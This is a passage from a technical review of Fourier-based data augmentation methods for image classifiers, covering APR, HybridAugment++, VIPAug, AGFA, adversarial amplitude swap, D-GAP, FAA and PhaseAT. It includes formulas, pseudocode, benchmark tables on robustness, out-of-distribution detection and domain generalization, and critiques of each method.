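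The phase in APR-S also comes from an altered view, so the method doesn't keep the phase of the original image. For example, a full inversion of brightness, the extreme case of solarizing, shifts every wave by 180 degrees and leaves all the amplitudes unchanged except the one at zero frequency. APR-S therefore combines an amplitude swap with ordinary augmentation. Chen and colleagues don't report a run that uses the nine operations without the swap, so their results don't show how much the swap contributes.

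APR-SP uses both versions. One pass through the training data looks like this:

```
for each minibatch (x, y):
    for each image in x, with probability p_S:          # APR-S
        v1, v2 = augment(image), augment(image)
        image  = IFFT( |FFT(v2)| * exp(i * angle(FFT(v1))) )
    x_new = x
    with probability p_P:                               # APR-P
        F = FFT(x)
        G = F in shuffled order
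        x_new = IFFT( |G| * exp(i * angle(F)) )
    update the network on (x, y) and (x_new, y)
```

In Chen and colleagues' released code, APR-P is the default and APR-S is an option. Their paper gives no values for the two probabilities. *HybridAugment++* (Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu, 2023), which builds on APR, applies its own paired version with probability 0.6 and its single-image version with probability 0.5.

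The transforms need little computation. By the usual estimate of 5N·log₂N operations for N pixels, a transform and its inverse take about 0.3 million operations on a 32×32 colour image. A ResNet-18 for images of this size needs roughly half a billion multiplications to classify one. APR-P adds more computation when it trains on the original and swapped images together, as *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (Tan, Kawamoto and Kera, 2023) describes it, because this doubles the number of images in each step.

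Chen and colleagues also compared which frequencies of noise each version protects against. They added a single wave to CIFAR-10 test images, one frequency at a time, and recorded the error rate. An ordinarily trained network had error rates above 80% for high-frequency waves. APR-P lowered the error at all frequencies, especially low and intermediate ones. APR-S helped with high frequencies but left the network sensitive to intermediate ones. The two versions partly make up for each other's weaknesses, which is a good reason to combine them.

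### Which donor's class should the network predict?

APR-P gives each swapped image the label of its phase donor. To test this choice, Chen and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 two output layers, one for the phase donor's class and one for the amplitude donor's. The training loss was

w · L(phase output, y_i) + (1 − w) · L(amplitude output, y_j),

and the final prediction was an average of the two outputs with the same weights. Accuracy rose with w, most clearly on corrupted images, and so did the ability to detect unknown classes.

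Lowering the weight w reduces the phase label's influence on what the network learns, but it also increases the amplitude output's influence on the final prediction, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Chen and colleagues treat the result as further proof of their corollaries about ordinary networks, but all the networks in this test trained on swapped images.

Tan and colleagues' 2023 study avoids the double role by training a separate ResNet-50 for each choice of label, using only swapped CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on normal test images was 92.7% with the phase donor's label, 51.7% with the amplitude donor's and 92.3% with both, compared with 94.1% for a network trained on the original images. Phase is the better source of labels, and losing the matching amplitude lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points.

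Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so 51.7% is well above chance, although Tan and colleagues emphasise how low it is. Because the partners were random, the amplitude spectrum was almost the only link between a swapped image and its amplitude donor's label. The spectrum must therefore contain a good deal of information about the class, at least in CIFAR-10. Mean colour might account for some of it, since ships and aeroplanes often appear against blue. The result is evidence against Xu and colleagues' conclusion that amplitude hardly contains any meaningful semantics.

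### Detecting images of unknown classes

A classifier trained on ten classes assigns one of them to any picture, even if the picture shows something else. Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise pictures that belong to none of the classes. Chen and colleagues treat an image as unknown if the network's highest class probability is low. They measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a random image from the known set gets a higher confidence than a random unknown one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

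The known set is CIFAR-10. The unknown images come from six sets: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-100, and two versions each of LSUN (scenes) and ImageNet. All the networks are ResNet-18s.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Mean AUROC, six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.0 | 88.6 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| Cutout | 95.8 | 93.6 | 86.4 | 91.0 |
| APR-S | 95.1 | 90.4 | 86.8 | 91.3 |
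| APR-P | 95.0 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 93.1 |
| CSI | 94.8 | 96.5 | 90.5 | 94.0 |
| APR-SP | 95.6 | 97.7 | 89.5 | 94.7 |

CSI is a contrastive method, which trains a network to distinguish an image and its altered copies from other images. APR-SP beats it on five of the six sets, but the average lead is only 0.7 points. CSI is better on CIFAR-100, whose pictures are the most similar to CIFAR-10's. APR's main advantage is simplicity, because it needs only the ordinary classification loss.

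The gain over plain training may be overstated because the plain network is rather weak. *Domain Generalization with Vital Phase Augmentation* (Lee, Lee and Myung, 2023) reports 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 baseline, 2.3 points higher than the plain network in the table. But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Mixup had the highest accuracy, 96.1%, and the lowest mean AUROC, 77.8.

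Chen and colleagues argue that networks become overconfident when an unknown image has a familiar amplitude spectrum. In two-dimensional plots, they could not separate the amplitudes of CIFAR-100 images from those of CIFAR-10 images. APR helped least on CIFAR-100, with a gain of 3.7 points compared with 9.1 on house numbers, although one might expect it to help most there if this overlap were the main problem. However, CIFAR-100 also shows similar kinds of objects to CIFAR-10, so it would be hard to detect by phase too.

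In a larger experiment, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-O, which contains pictures from other classes. APR-SP raised the AUROC from 40.9 to 62.3. The baseline is worse than guessing because ImageNet-O consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 had confidently misclassified. Almost any change to the network's training might improve on such a baseline, so this gain is weaker evidence for APR than its size suggests.

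### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image, chosen to mislead a particular network as much as possible. For CIFAR-10, the change to each pixel value is usually limited to 8/255 of the full range. The standard defence, adversarial training, teaches the network to classify attacked images correctly. Chen and colleagues added APR to a fast form of this defence, which creates each attacked image with a single step along the network's gradient. They then measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks.

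| Training | Clean images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 83.3 | 43.2 |
| with Cutout | 81.3 | 41.6 |
| with APR-P | 85.3 | 44.1 |
| with APR-S | 83.5 | 45.0 |
| with APR-SP | 84.3 | 45.7 |

APR-SP adds 2.5 points under attack and 1.0 on clean images. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error on each score is about half a point, so the gain under attack is probably not due to the choice of test images. Scores can also vary between training runs, and Chen and colleagues don't report repeated runs. Yucel and colleagues list nearly the same scores for APR-SP, 84.4 on clean images and 45.4 under attack. But *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (Tan, Kawamoto and Kera, 2022) reports that adversarial training with APR-SP performed worse than other baselines in its experiments.

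Adversarial training provides nearly all of the robustness in the table. Using Chen and colleagues' released code, Tan and colleagues trained three kinds of network with APR-SP but without adversarial training, then attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps. At a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy was between 0.0% and 0.3%, about the same as after ordinary training. The APR-SP ResNet-18 kept 66.2% accuracy under a single-step attack of the same size, so testing with only this weaker attack would have made it look fairly robust.

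The failure is unsurprising because APR draws its amplitudes at random, while an attacker searches for the change that most harms the network under attack. The attacker can also change the phase, which APR-P never does. A later method, *DAT* (2024), adds amplitude changes to adversarial training and generates them with a second network.

In the 2023 study, Tan and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on phase-only images kept 15.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.6% for APR-P. Its accuracy on clean images was about seven points lower than with ordinary training. PGD relies on gradients and can fail when they are uninformative, so a different attack might break this network too.

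### HybridAugment++

HybridAugment++ combines APR with an exchange of fine detail. Yucel and colleagues split an image x into a blurred version L(x) and the remaining detail, H(x) = x − L(x). Their simpler method, HybridAugment, adds the detail of one image to the blurred version of another. HybridAugment++ also swaps the amplitude, so its paired version uses three images:

x̂ = APR-P( L(x_i), x_z ) + H(x_j).

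Image x_i supplies the phase and the label, x_z supplies the amplitude, and x_j supplies the fine detail. A single-image version uses different altered views of one picture instead, and the two versions can be used together. Yucel and colleagues split the frequencies with a blur instead of a Fourier transform because they found it faster and better in practice, though the amplitude swap still needs a Fourier transform.

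Blurring x_i has no effect in the printed formula, because APR-P uses only the phase of its first input and a Gaussian blur doesn't change phases. The swap is limited to low frequencies only if the amplitude donor is blurred. Yucel and colleagues describe their pseudocode for the single-image version as blurring both inputs, and they probably intended the same here.

The blur is also very mild. With their settings, a 3×3 kernel and a standard deviation of half a pixel, it keeps 57% of the strength of the finest horizontal and vertical waves and 33% of the finest diagonal ones. The detail from x_j therefore contains at most 43% and 67% of their strength, respectively, and almost nothing at low frequencies. It looks like a faint overlay of another picture's edges, which helps explain why accuracy dropped severely when Yucel and colleagues used the label of x_j.

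The overlay has its own phase, so HybridAugment++, unlike APR-P, changes the phase of x_i. Yucel and colleagues also tried swapping the amplitude before exchanging the detail, which worked poorly. One reason they give for rejecting that order is that the frequencies of the phase component are not well defined. This reason is unconvincing, since every Fourier coefficient has both a frequency and a phase.

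HybridAugment++ improves little on APR in the tasks covered in this section. With fast adversarial training, the full version scored 46.0% under AutoAttack, 0.6 points above APR-SP, and 82.8% on clean images, 1.6 points below it. Its mean AUROC for detecting unknown classes was 94.2, compared with 94.7 for APR-SP. Combining the paired version of HybridAugment++ with APR-S also gave 94.7.

### Varying the phase as well

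Lee and colleagues based vital phase augmentation (VIPAug) on the observation that corruptions disturb phase as well as amplitude. In an ImageNet example, medium-strength corruptions changed most of the phases. A network trained only on intact phases may not be robust to these changes, so VIPAug takes its amplitudes from APR-SP and varies the phases too.

The method of Lee and colleagues protects the phases of strong waves more than those of weak ones. It divides the amplitude spectrum into blocks of 2×2 coefficients and calls the phase of the largest coefficient in each block "vital". Lee and colleagues argue that these phases contain more of the features that stay the same across domains. These phases are also less sensitive to noise. For example, noise of size 1 at right angles to a coefficient changes its phase by about 6 degrees if the amplitude is 10, but by 45 degrees if the amplitude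 is 1.

VIPAug then changes the phases in two ways:

- VIPAug-G adds Gaussian noise to every phase, with a larger standard deviation for the non-vital ones.
- VIPAug-F keeps the vital phases and replaces the others with those of a random fractal image. At low frequencies, it also keeps the second-strongest phase in each block.

Lee and colleagues chose fractals because fractals belong to no class and so can't suggest a wrong label. Using pictures from ImageNet or GTA5 instead lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most 0.4 points.

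Even with three quarters of the phases replaced, the remaining quarter holds much of the picture. If the energies in a block vary like those of random noise, the largest of the four has on average 52% of the block's energy, and the largest two together have 79%. After an amplitude swap, however, the waves with the vital phases may no longer be strong.

The Gaussian noise, by contrast, is tiny. Its standard deviation for non-vital phases is 0.014 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on ImageNet, or 0.8 and 0.3 degrees if the values are in radians, as the formula implies. In a picture with ordinary contrast, this typically changes each pixel by less than one grey level. Yet on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, VIPAug-G improved on APR-SP by more than VIPAug-F did. Such small phase changes are unlikely to explain the larger gain, and other differences in training may matter more.

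One possible reason that VIPAug has a lower error than APR-SP on corrupted CIFAR-100 images is how it applies the Fourier transform. Lee and colleagues transform the three colour channels together, as a third dimension, instead of separately. With separate transforms, VIPAug's error was 2.3 points higher, which would make it worse than the APR-SP result they report.

The joint transform changes which colour information counts as phase. Across the channels, the zero-frequency coefficient is their sum. The other two coefficients describe how the channels differ, with the strength of the difference as amplitude and the hue as phase. Suppose the first image has a mean colour of (6, 3, 3) in red, green and blue, a dull red, and takes its amplitudes from a second image with a mean of (2, 2, 8), a strong blue. Separate transforms give the first image a mean of (2, 2, 8), so it turns blue. The joint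 transform gives it a mean of (8, 2, 2), which is still red but has the second image's brightness and strength of colour.

Lee and colleagues also reversed the roles on ImageNet-100, disturbing the vital phases strongly and the weaker ones only slightly. This raised VIPAug's mCE from 63.2 to 68.2, compared with 65.4 for APR-SP. Strong waves clearly need more protection, as expected from their larger share of the picture. But the test compares two ways of disturbing the phase, so it can't show that VIPAug beats APR-SP because it disturbs the weak waves.

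## Adversarially chosen amplitude changes

Training with randomly chosen amplitudes exposes a network to many ordinary changes of appearance, but rarely to the ones it handles worst. For example, networks trained with APR-SP alone had almost zero accuracy under the PGD attack. Other methods search for amplitudes that worsen the current network's predictions, then train the network on images with those amplitudes.

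Suppose every amplitude is raised or lowered by the same small amount, and the loss is about equally sensitive to each. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of amplitudes. If the gradient of the loss is used to pick the directions that raise it, the effects add up. A 32×32 colour image has 1,542 independent amplitudes, because nearly every amplitude is duplicated by its mirror image. By this rough estimate, the adversarial change raises the loss about √1542 ≈ 39 times as much as a typical random change.

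Searching for the hardest amplitude changes may help in domain generalization, where the target domain is unknown, because a network that copes with the hardest appearance in some range should cope with the rest of that range. But real differences between cameras or painting styles aren't chosen to confuse a network, so the training may prepare it for changes that never occur and reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. The search also needs limits, because without them it can produce an image that nobody can recognise, which makes the label wrong.

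### A generator of difficult amplitudes

Kim and colleagues call their method Adversarial Generation of Fourier Amplitude (AGFA). It treats domain generalization as domain adaptation to an invented target domain, which a generator network makes as hard as possible for the current classifier. As in the shared recipe, a source image x supplies the phase P(x) and the label y. The generator computes the new amplitude spectrum A from 100 random numbers. It outputs non-negative values for half of the spectrum, and mirroring supplies the rest.

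A linear generator worked best. A 224×224 colour image has about 75,000 independent amplitudes, but a linear map from 100 numbers can vary them in at most 100 independent ways. The result is therefore only the worst domain this small generator can produce. The generator never sees the source image, so it learns one distribution of amplitudes that is hard for the source images in general, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack computes a separate change for each image.

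Some earlier methods trained a generator to fool a domain classifier, a network that predicts which domain an image comes from. An image can look like no known domain and still be easy to recognise, so Kim and colleagues train the generator against the object classifier instead. Training alternates between updating the generator to increase disagreement among plausible classifiers and updating the classifier to reduce it.

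### How AGFA measures disagreement

The reason for using disagreement comes from a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues about domain adaptation. For a classifier h, it bounds the error on the target domain T in terms of the source domain S:

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + max |d_S(h, h′) − d_T(h, h′)| + e*.

Here e is an error rate, d(h, h′) is the share of images on which two classifiers disagree, and the maximum covers all pairs of classifiers under consideration. The last term, e*, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on both domains.

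For classifiers that do well on the source, e_S and d_S are both close to zero, which leaves the largest disagreement on the target plus e*. Disagreement matters because when two classifiers give different answers for the same image, at least one must be wrong. They can also all agree on a wrong answer, and e* covers that case.

An earlier adaptation method trained two classifiers to disagree as much as possible. Adding a generator to that would nest one adversarial game inside another and make training hard. AGFA avoids this by giving the weights of the last layer a Gaussian distribution instead of fixed values. Each draw gives one plausible classifier. The distribution is wider for weights that the source images determine less well.

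The score of class j for an image is a weighted sum of the image's features, so it is Gaussian too, with a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j that have simple formulas. Plausible classifiers agree if the leading class stays ahead even when its score is unusually low and its rival's is unusually high. The unsupervised loss measures how far an image falls short of this:

max(0, 1 + second-highest(μ_j + 1.96σ_j) − highest(μ_j − 1.96σ_j)).

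The supervised version uses the label y, which the generated image inherits with its phase:

max(0, 1 + max over j ≠ y of (μ_j + 1.96σ_j) − (μ_y − 1.96σ_y)).

An example with two classes shows the difference.

| Situation | True class, μ and σ | Rival, μ and σ | Unsupervised loss | Supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and certain | 5 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right but uncertain | 5 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
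| Wrong and certain | 2 and 0.5 | 5 and 0.5 | 0 | 5.96 |

The unsupervised loss does not penalise the third situation, in which nearly all plausible classifiers make the same mistake. The supervised loss penalises it heavily, and Kim and colleagues argue that this also reduces e*.

Both losses are conservative substitutes for the actual disagreement. In the second situation, only about 1.7% of the plausible classifiers would choose the rival, because its score is rarely very high when the true class's score is very low. All these classifiers also share the same features, so none can detect anything the features leave out. With labels, the method is close to ordinary adversarial training with an uncertainty margin, so the theorem is more a motivation for AGFA than a guarantee of the result. Kim and colleagues mention work that found the bound may be loose in some cases.

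The classifier's training objective combines the supervised loss, weighted by 0.1, with a standard objective for fitting the Gaussian to the labelled source images. At test time, AGFA uses an ordinary classifier with the Gaussian's mean weights.

### Mixing the generated amplitudes back

An unrestricted generator can win by destroying the image. If it sets every amplitude to zero, the result is black, whatever the phase. AGFA therefore averages the generated spectrum with the original one:

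A ← λA + (1 − λ)A(x), with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and a fixed maximum.

This is amplitude mix with a generated donor, so every wave keeps at least 1 − λ times its original strength. A very large generated amplitude at one frequency could still cover the object with stripes.

The PACS ablation removes one part of AGFA at a time, with a ResNet-50. SWAD averages the classifier's weights over many training steps.

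| Version | Art | Cartoons | Photos | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AGFA | 89.80 | 85.16 | 97.59 | 84.67 | 89.30 |
| Unsupervised loss | 88.94 | 83.83 | 97.27 | 81.77 | 87.95 |
| Generator of whole images | 88.85 | 83.62 | 97.23 | 82.10 | 87.95 |
| Without mixing back | 88.90 | 81.80 | 97.43 | 80.86 | 87.25 |
| Without SWAD | 84.20 | 81.56 | 94.83 | 79.28 | 84.97 |

Weight averaging contributes the most, 4.3 points. SWAD with ordinary training reaches 88.1, and the adversarial amplitudes add 1.2 points. That gain depends on both mixing and the labels, because removing either leaves AGFA slightly below SWAD alone.

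Kim and colleagues conclude from the third row that generating amplitudes beats generating pixels. The comparison is uneven because a whole image generated from random numbers has no label, so the pixel generator had to use the unsupervised loss. Both generators scored 87.95 under that loss. The advantage of amplitudes in this test is that they come with a label. A generator that added a pixel pattern to a labelled source image would also have a label, but the ablation doesn't include such a generator.

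### Taking the amplitude from an attacked image

In adversarial amplitude swap, Tan and colleagues need no generator. They attack an image x in the usual way, by changing its pixels, and obtain x_adv. They then keep only the attack's effect on the amplitude:

x_AA = F⁻¹[ A(x_adv) · e^(iP(x)) ].

Conversely, the "adversarial phase" image combines the original amplitude with the attacked phase. The attack starts over at each training step, so the amplitudes adapt to the network's current weaknesses.

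The main constraint is the attack's limit, again 8/255 per pixel. Swapping amplitudes cannot increase the total energy of the change. The distance between two complex numbers is at least the difference between their magnitudes, so replacing only the amplitude moves each Fourier coefficient no farther than the full attack did. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of the squared pixel changes is no larger either. If the attack changes coefficients equally in all directions, about half of its energy goes into amplitude and half into phase.

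An attack's phase changes do more harm than its amplitude changes. When Tan and colleagues applied PGD to a WideResNet trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, its error rose from 6.0% to 99.8%. Keeping only the amplitude changes gave an error of 36.0%, and keeping only the phase changes gave 76.5%. The order was the same for two other networks. This counts against the hypothesis of Chen and colleagues that ordinary networks respond more to amplitude than to phase, at least for small, targeted changes. As with noise, the phases of weak high-frequency waves are the easiest to disturb.

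Training on the adversarial amplitudes gives a compromise between accuracy and robustness. The table shows the WideResNet's accuracy after training with PGD attacks. Each network except the first trained on both clean and altered images.

| Training images | Clean test images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 94.1 | 0.2 |
| Clean and attacked | 83.8 | 46.2 |
| Clean and adversarial amplitude | 88.5 | 42.6 |
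| Clean and adversarial phase | 86.2 | 39.6 |

Training with adversarial amplitudes gives accuracy 4.7 points higher than standard adversarial training on clean images, but 3.6 points lower under attack. The accuracy under attack may be overstated for both methods, because the test attack moves in steps of 0.1, about three times the total limit of 8/255 if the step and the limit use the same scale. An attack with finer steps might find more errors.

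Tan and colleagues also report that the swap prevents catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the single-step attack used in training but not other attacks. A ResNet-18 trained on clean and single-step attacked images had only 3.4% accuracy against PGD attacks. Using adversarial amplitudes raised this to 30.6%, and using adversarial phases raised it to 33.5%. Since both help, the benefit probably comes from weakening the attack, not from anything special about amplitude.

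The benefit nearly disappears when the training attack is very strong. When the attack could change pixels by up to half the full range, the network trained with adversarial amplitudes kept 93.7% accuracy on clean images but only 2.1% under PGD.

*DAT* (dual adversarial training) instead generates amplitudes with a second network, as AGFA does, and mixes them with those of the training image.

### Frequencies a network relies on too much

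A network can learn to recognise a class from a few frequencies that happen to distinguish it in the training set. In *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) call these frequency shortcuts and try to disrupt them. They train on a single source domain, so they cannot compare domains to find which frequencies are unreliable.

They base their method on an analysis of linear convolutional networks by Pinson and colleagues. If r_j is a filter's strength at frequency j, then early in training

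rate of growth of r_j² = c · r_j² · φ_j · (s − a).

Here φ_j is the strength of that frequency in one of the main patterns that distinguish the class averages, and s − a is how much of the pattern the network has yet to learn. While s − a stays roughly constant, r_j² grows exponentially. If one frequency is twice as strong in the pattern as another, its r_j² grows a hundredfold in the time the other's grows tenfold. Changing the amplitudes in the training data should therefore change which frequencies the network learns. The formula applies to linear networks, and He and colleagues extend it to ordinary ones by analogy.

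Their first module, adversarial amplitude uncertainty augmentation (AAUA), changes low frequencies. It computes the mean μ and the variance σ of the amplitudes in a low-frequency window of random size, separately for each colour channel. It also computes how much μ and σ vary between the images of a batch, which gives the standard deviations Σ_μ and Σ_σ. It then shifts both statistics and rescales the amplitudes to match:

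μ′ = μ + d_μ · Σ_μ, σ′ = σ + d_σ · Σ_σ,
A′ = σ′ · (A − μ)/σ + μ′.

The method chooses d_μ and d_σ adversarially. In each of five steps, it adds the sign of the loss's gradient to each number, which raises or lowers it by one. The search controls only these two numbers per channel, measured in standard deviations of the channel's statistics within the batch. If both start at zero, the statistics can move by up to five standard deviations, well beyond the variation in most batches.

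The rescaling can also disturb the phase, and the printed formulas don't prevent this. If σ doubles and μ stays the same, every amplitude below half the mean becomes negative, which shifts that wave by 180 degrees.

The second module, adversarial amplitude dropout (AAD), covers all frequencies. He and colleagues added it because a network that can no longer rely on low frequencies may start using noise in the high ones. AAD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each amplitude and scales the gradients to between 0 and 1. It then sets an amplitude to zero if its scaled gradient is at least as large as a random number between 0 and 1, so it is most likely to remove the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive.

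The printed scaling for AAD, (x − max)/(max − min), gives values between −1 and 0, so almost nothing would ever drop out. The numerator should be x − min. He and colleagues say that the gradient's magnitude is what matters, but the formula also uses its sign. Even with magnitudes, AAD would favor dropping the waves to which the loss is most sensitive, which are not necessarily those whose removal raises it. To a first approximation, removing a wave raises the loss only if its gradient is negative, because a positive gradient means that weakening the wave lowers the loss.

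Models trained on one PACS domain and tested on the other three averaged 46.1% with ordinary training, 59.1% with FACT and 67.9% with the full method. FFM, an earlier frequency method in the same table, scored higher, at 70.4%. AAUA accounts for most of the full method's gain. With a consistency loss, AAUA reached 66.5% without AAD, and AAD reached 63.9% without AAUA. No version in this ablation draws d_μ and d_σ at random, so it is unclear how much the adversarial search contributes beyond the size of the changes.

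He and colleagues also tested for shortcuts directly. They filtered images from ten ImageNet classes to keep only each class's dominant frequencies, which destroyed most of the recognisable content. A network that still assigns the right class to such images is probably using a shortcut. The rate of correct assignments fell from 0.286 with ordinary training to 0.212 with both modules, and the rate of false ones fell from 0.041 to 0.030. With FACT, the rate of correct assignments was slightly lower than with ordinary training, at 0.274, but the rate of false ones was higher, at 0.048. He and colleagues interpret such mixed results as more reliance on shortcuts, although only the rise in false assignments supports that reading. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established how robust the measure is.

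### Gradient-guided mixing with a target domain

*D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same gradients to decide how strongly to mix in the amplitudes of an unlabelled target image, rather than to make an adversarial change. It mixes more strongly at frequencies to which the network is sensitive. Because it uses target images, D-GAP is a domain adaptation method.

For a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, the sensitivity G(u,v) is the absolute gradient of the loss with respect to the source amplitude. Inside a square window of frequencies, D-GAP turns it into a mixing weight:

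D = clip( sigmoid( (G − mean of G) / standard deviation of G ), d_min, d_max ),
A_mix = (1 − D) · A(x₁) + D · A(x₂).

Unless the clipping intervenes, a frequency of average sensitivity gets a weight of 0.5. One standard deviation above the average gives 0.73 and one below gives 0.27. The weights depend only on relative sensitivity, so a network that hardly uses amplitude gets as much mixing as one that depends on it. D-GAP also doesn't check whether the change raises the loss, since the target image determines the direction. It is guided by gradients without being adversarial in the strict sense. (The printed reconstruction formula has the same minus sign in the phase exponent as Xu and colleagues' paper.)

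Because amplitude mixing can blur an image or add artefacts, D-GAP also blends the images in pixel space. It averages the source image x₁ and the target image x₂ with weights 1 − λ₁ and λ₁, then averages the result with the amplitude-mixed image, using weights λ₂ and 1 − λ₂. The target image therefore appears with a weight of λ₁λ₂. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.5, the final image contains a faint copy of the target, including its phase, with a weight of 0.25. The label has to come from the source image because the target is unlabelled.

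The main tests cover wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tumour detection at new hospitals (Camelyon17), bird calls in new habitats, and galaxies seen through a different telescope. The table gives macro F1 on the target domain for wildlife and bird calls, and accuracy for tumours and galaxies. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one score, and macro F1 weights all classes equally.

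| Version | Wildlife | Tumours | Bird calls | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Pixel blend only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 68.2 |
| Amplitude mix only | 35.6 | 95.7 | 37.6 | 77.9 |
| Fixed low-frequency mask instead of gradients | 36.0 | 96.1 | 38.4 | 80.5 |
| Full D-GAP | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 83.4 |

Amplitude mixing provides most of the improvement. Gradient guidance adds 0.3 to 2.9 points over a fixed low-frequency mask. Used alone, the pixel blend reduces performance on two datasets, with a drop of more than 21 points on tumours. When combined with amplitude mixing, it adds 0.7 to 5.5 points.

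The best general-purpose competitors scored 34.7, 92.2, 35.1 and 74.1. FACT was the best of them on wildlife and bird calls, and SAM, another frequency-mixing method, was the best on the other two. FACT was designed to work without target images, so part of D-GAP's lead may come from its access to them.

On PACS, D-GAP averaged 89.0%, compared with 87.9% for FACT. Wang and colleagues report using a ResNet-18, but their baseline of 84.08% is identical to the one Xu and colleagues reported for the larger ResNet-50. D-GAP's average can't be reliably compared with ResNet-18 results until it is clear which network was used.

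D-GAP assumes that the most sensitive frequencies reflect the domain more than the class. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared the most sensitive 10% of frequencies for pairs of images. On the galaxy data, the overlap was 0.555 for different classes in the same domain and 0.545 for the same class in different domains. The difference is in the predicted direction but very small, so the sensitive frequencies probably carry class information as well. Computing the gradients also slows training. A training step took 90 milliseconds, compared with 63 for FACT and 24 for ordinary training.

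### Perturbing whole frequency bands

D-GAP changes phase through its pixel blend, whereas Fourier adversarial attacking (FAA), an earlier adaptation method, can change phase directly in the spectrum. Huang, Guan and colleagues (2021) developed FAA in *RDA* to stop networks from overfitting to the labelled source images and to their own unreliable predictions on target images.

FAA divides the spectrum into 192 rings around the zero frequency. A small gate network chooses which rings to perturb. In those rings, FAA mixes the source coefficients z with the coefficients z_ref of a random target image:

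ẑ = S · z + (1 − S) · z_ref,

where a second small network sets the weights S between 0 and 1. These are complex coefficients, not amplitudes. For the four-pixel strips, a and b have the coefficients 8i and 4 − 4i at k = 1. An even mix gives 2 + 2i, which moves the phase from 90° to 45° and makes the amplitude 2.83, lower than either original. An amplitude mix would have given 6.83i, with the phase intact.

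The attacking networks learn to maximise

task loss − gate loss − reconstruction loss.

The gate loss applies when more than 10% of the rings (19 of 192) are open. For the reconstruction loss, another network rebuilds the original image from the untouched rings, and the loss is its error. This favors choosing rings whose content is redundant given the rest of the spectrum. FAA does not limit how strongly it changes the chosen rings. Huang and colleagues consider large changes necessary because the gap between domains is large.

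Training switches between attack and defence according to the entropy of the network's predictions. While the average entropy is above a threshold, the network trains on the perturbed images. When it falls below the threshold, the network stays fixed and the attacking networks train instead. This keeps the losses from getting very close to zero.

On GTA5 to Cityscapes, FAA raised the mIoU of a source-only network from 36.6 to 45.2 and that of the full FDA procedure from 50.5 to 52.8. On SYNTHIA to Cityscapes, it raised FDA's score for vegetation, one of that method's weakest results, from 61.7 to 81.8.

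The adversarial search may contribute little to the source-only gain. Yang and Soatto's plain amplitude swap, which also puts target content into source images, scored 44.64 with a similar network. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, FAA added 7.5 points to a self-training method, while several standard remedies for overfitting added between 0.5 and 1.7. But these remedies don't put target content into source images, and the comparison doesn't include a version of FAA that opens rings at random.

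FAA's gains can't come entirely from target content, though. When Huang and colleagues applied FAA only to target images, so that both images in a mix came from the target domain, the self-training method still improved from 42.6 to 48.5.

### Perturbing phase and keeping amplitude

*PhaseAT* (Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual roles of amplitude and phase by perturbing the phase adversarially while keeping every amplitude and the label. Its tasks are detecting tumours at five hospitals (Camelyon17) and grading diabetic eye disease in four collections of retinal images.

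PhaseAT converts an image to a brightness channel and two colour channels and changes only the brightness. If X is the Fourier transform of the brightness channel, the new transform is

X′ = |X| · e^(i(P + δ)), with every |δ| ≤ ε.

The shifts δ start at zero and change in five steps:

δ ← clip( δ + 0.2 · W · sign(g), −ε, ε ),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the phase. The mask W is the size of g scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the most influential frequencies move most. The network then trains with equal weight on the original and the altered image. If the angles are in radians, no phase can shift by more than 1 radian, or 57°, and most shift by much less. Wichmann and colleagues found that people could still spot animals when random shifts reached 90°, although a tumour may depend on finer structure than an animal does.

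With training on four hospitals and testing on the fifth, the versions of the method had the following average accuracies.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9 |
| Adversarial amplitude, phase fixed | 77.9 |
| Adversarial amplitude and phase | 78.5 |
| Random phase shifts within the same limit | 81.9 |
| Adversarial phase without the mask | 56.5 |
| PhaseAT | 85.7 |

On retinal images, PhaseAT raised the average from 51.8% to 58.1% in networks that started from random weights. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, it raised the average on Camelyon17 only from 90.7% to 91.7%, with a gain of 6.2 points at one hospital and a loss of 5.7 at another. Pretraining alone added more than PhaseAT did.

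Other results for the same task suggest that amplitude augmentation can help, even though changing amplitudes achieved nothing in the table. RAS⁴DG, a method in Sharshar and colleagues' comparison that varies the amplitude at random, averaged 81.6%, almost the same as random phase shifts. D-GAP's amplitude mixing also helped on Camelyon17. The version that failed probably had a specific weakness. Hospitals stain their tissue slides differently, so much of the variation is in colour, which an amplitude attack would miss if it changed only brightness, as PhaseAT's phase attack does.

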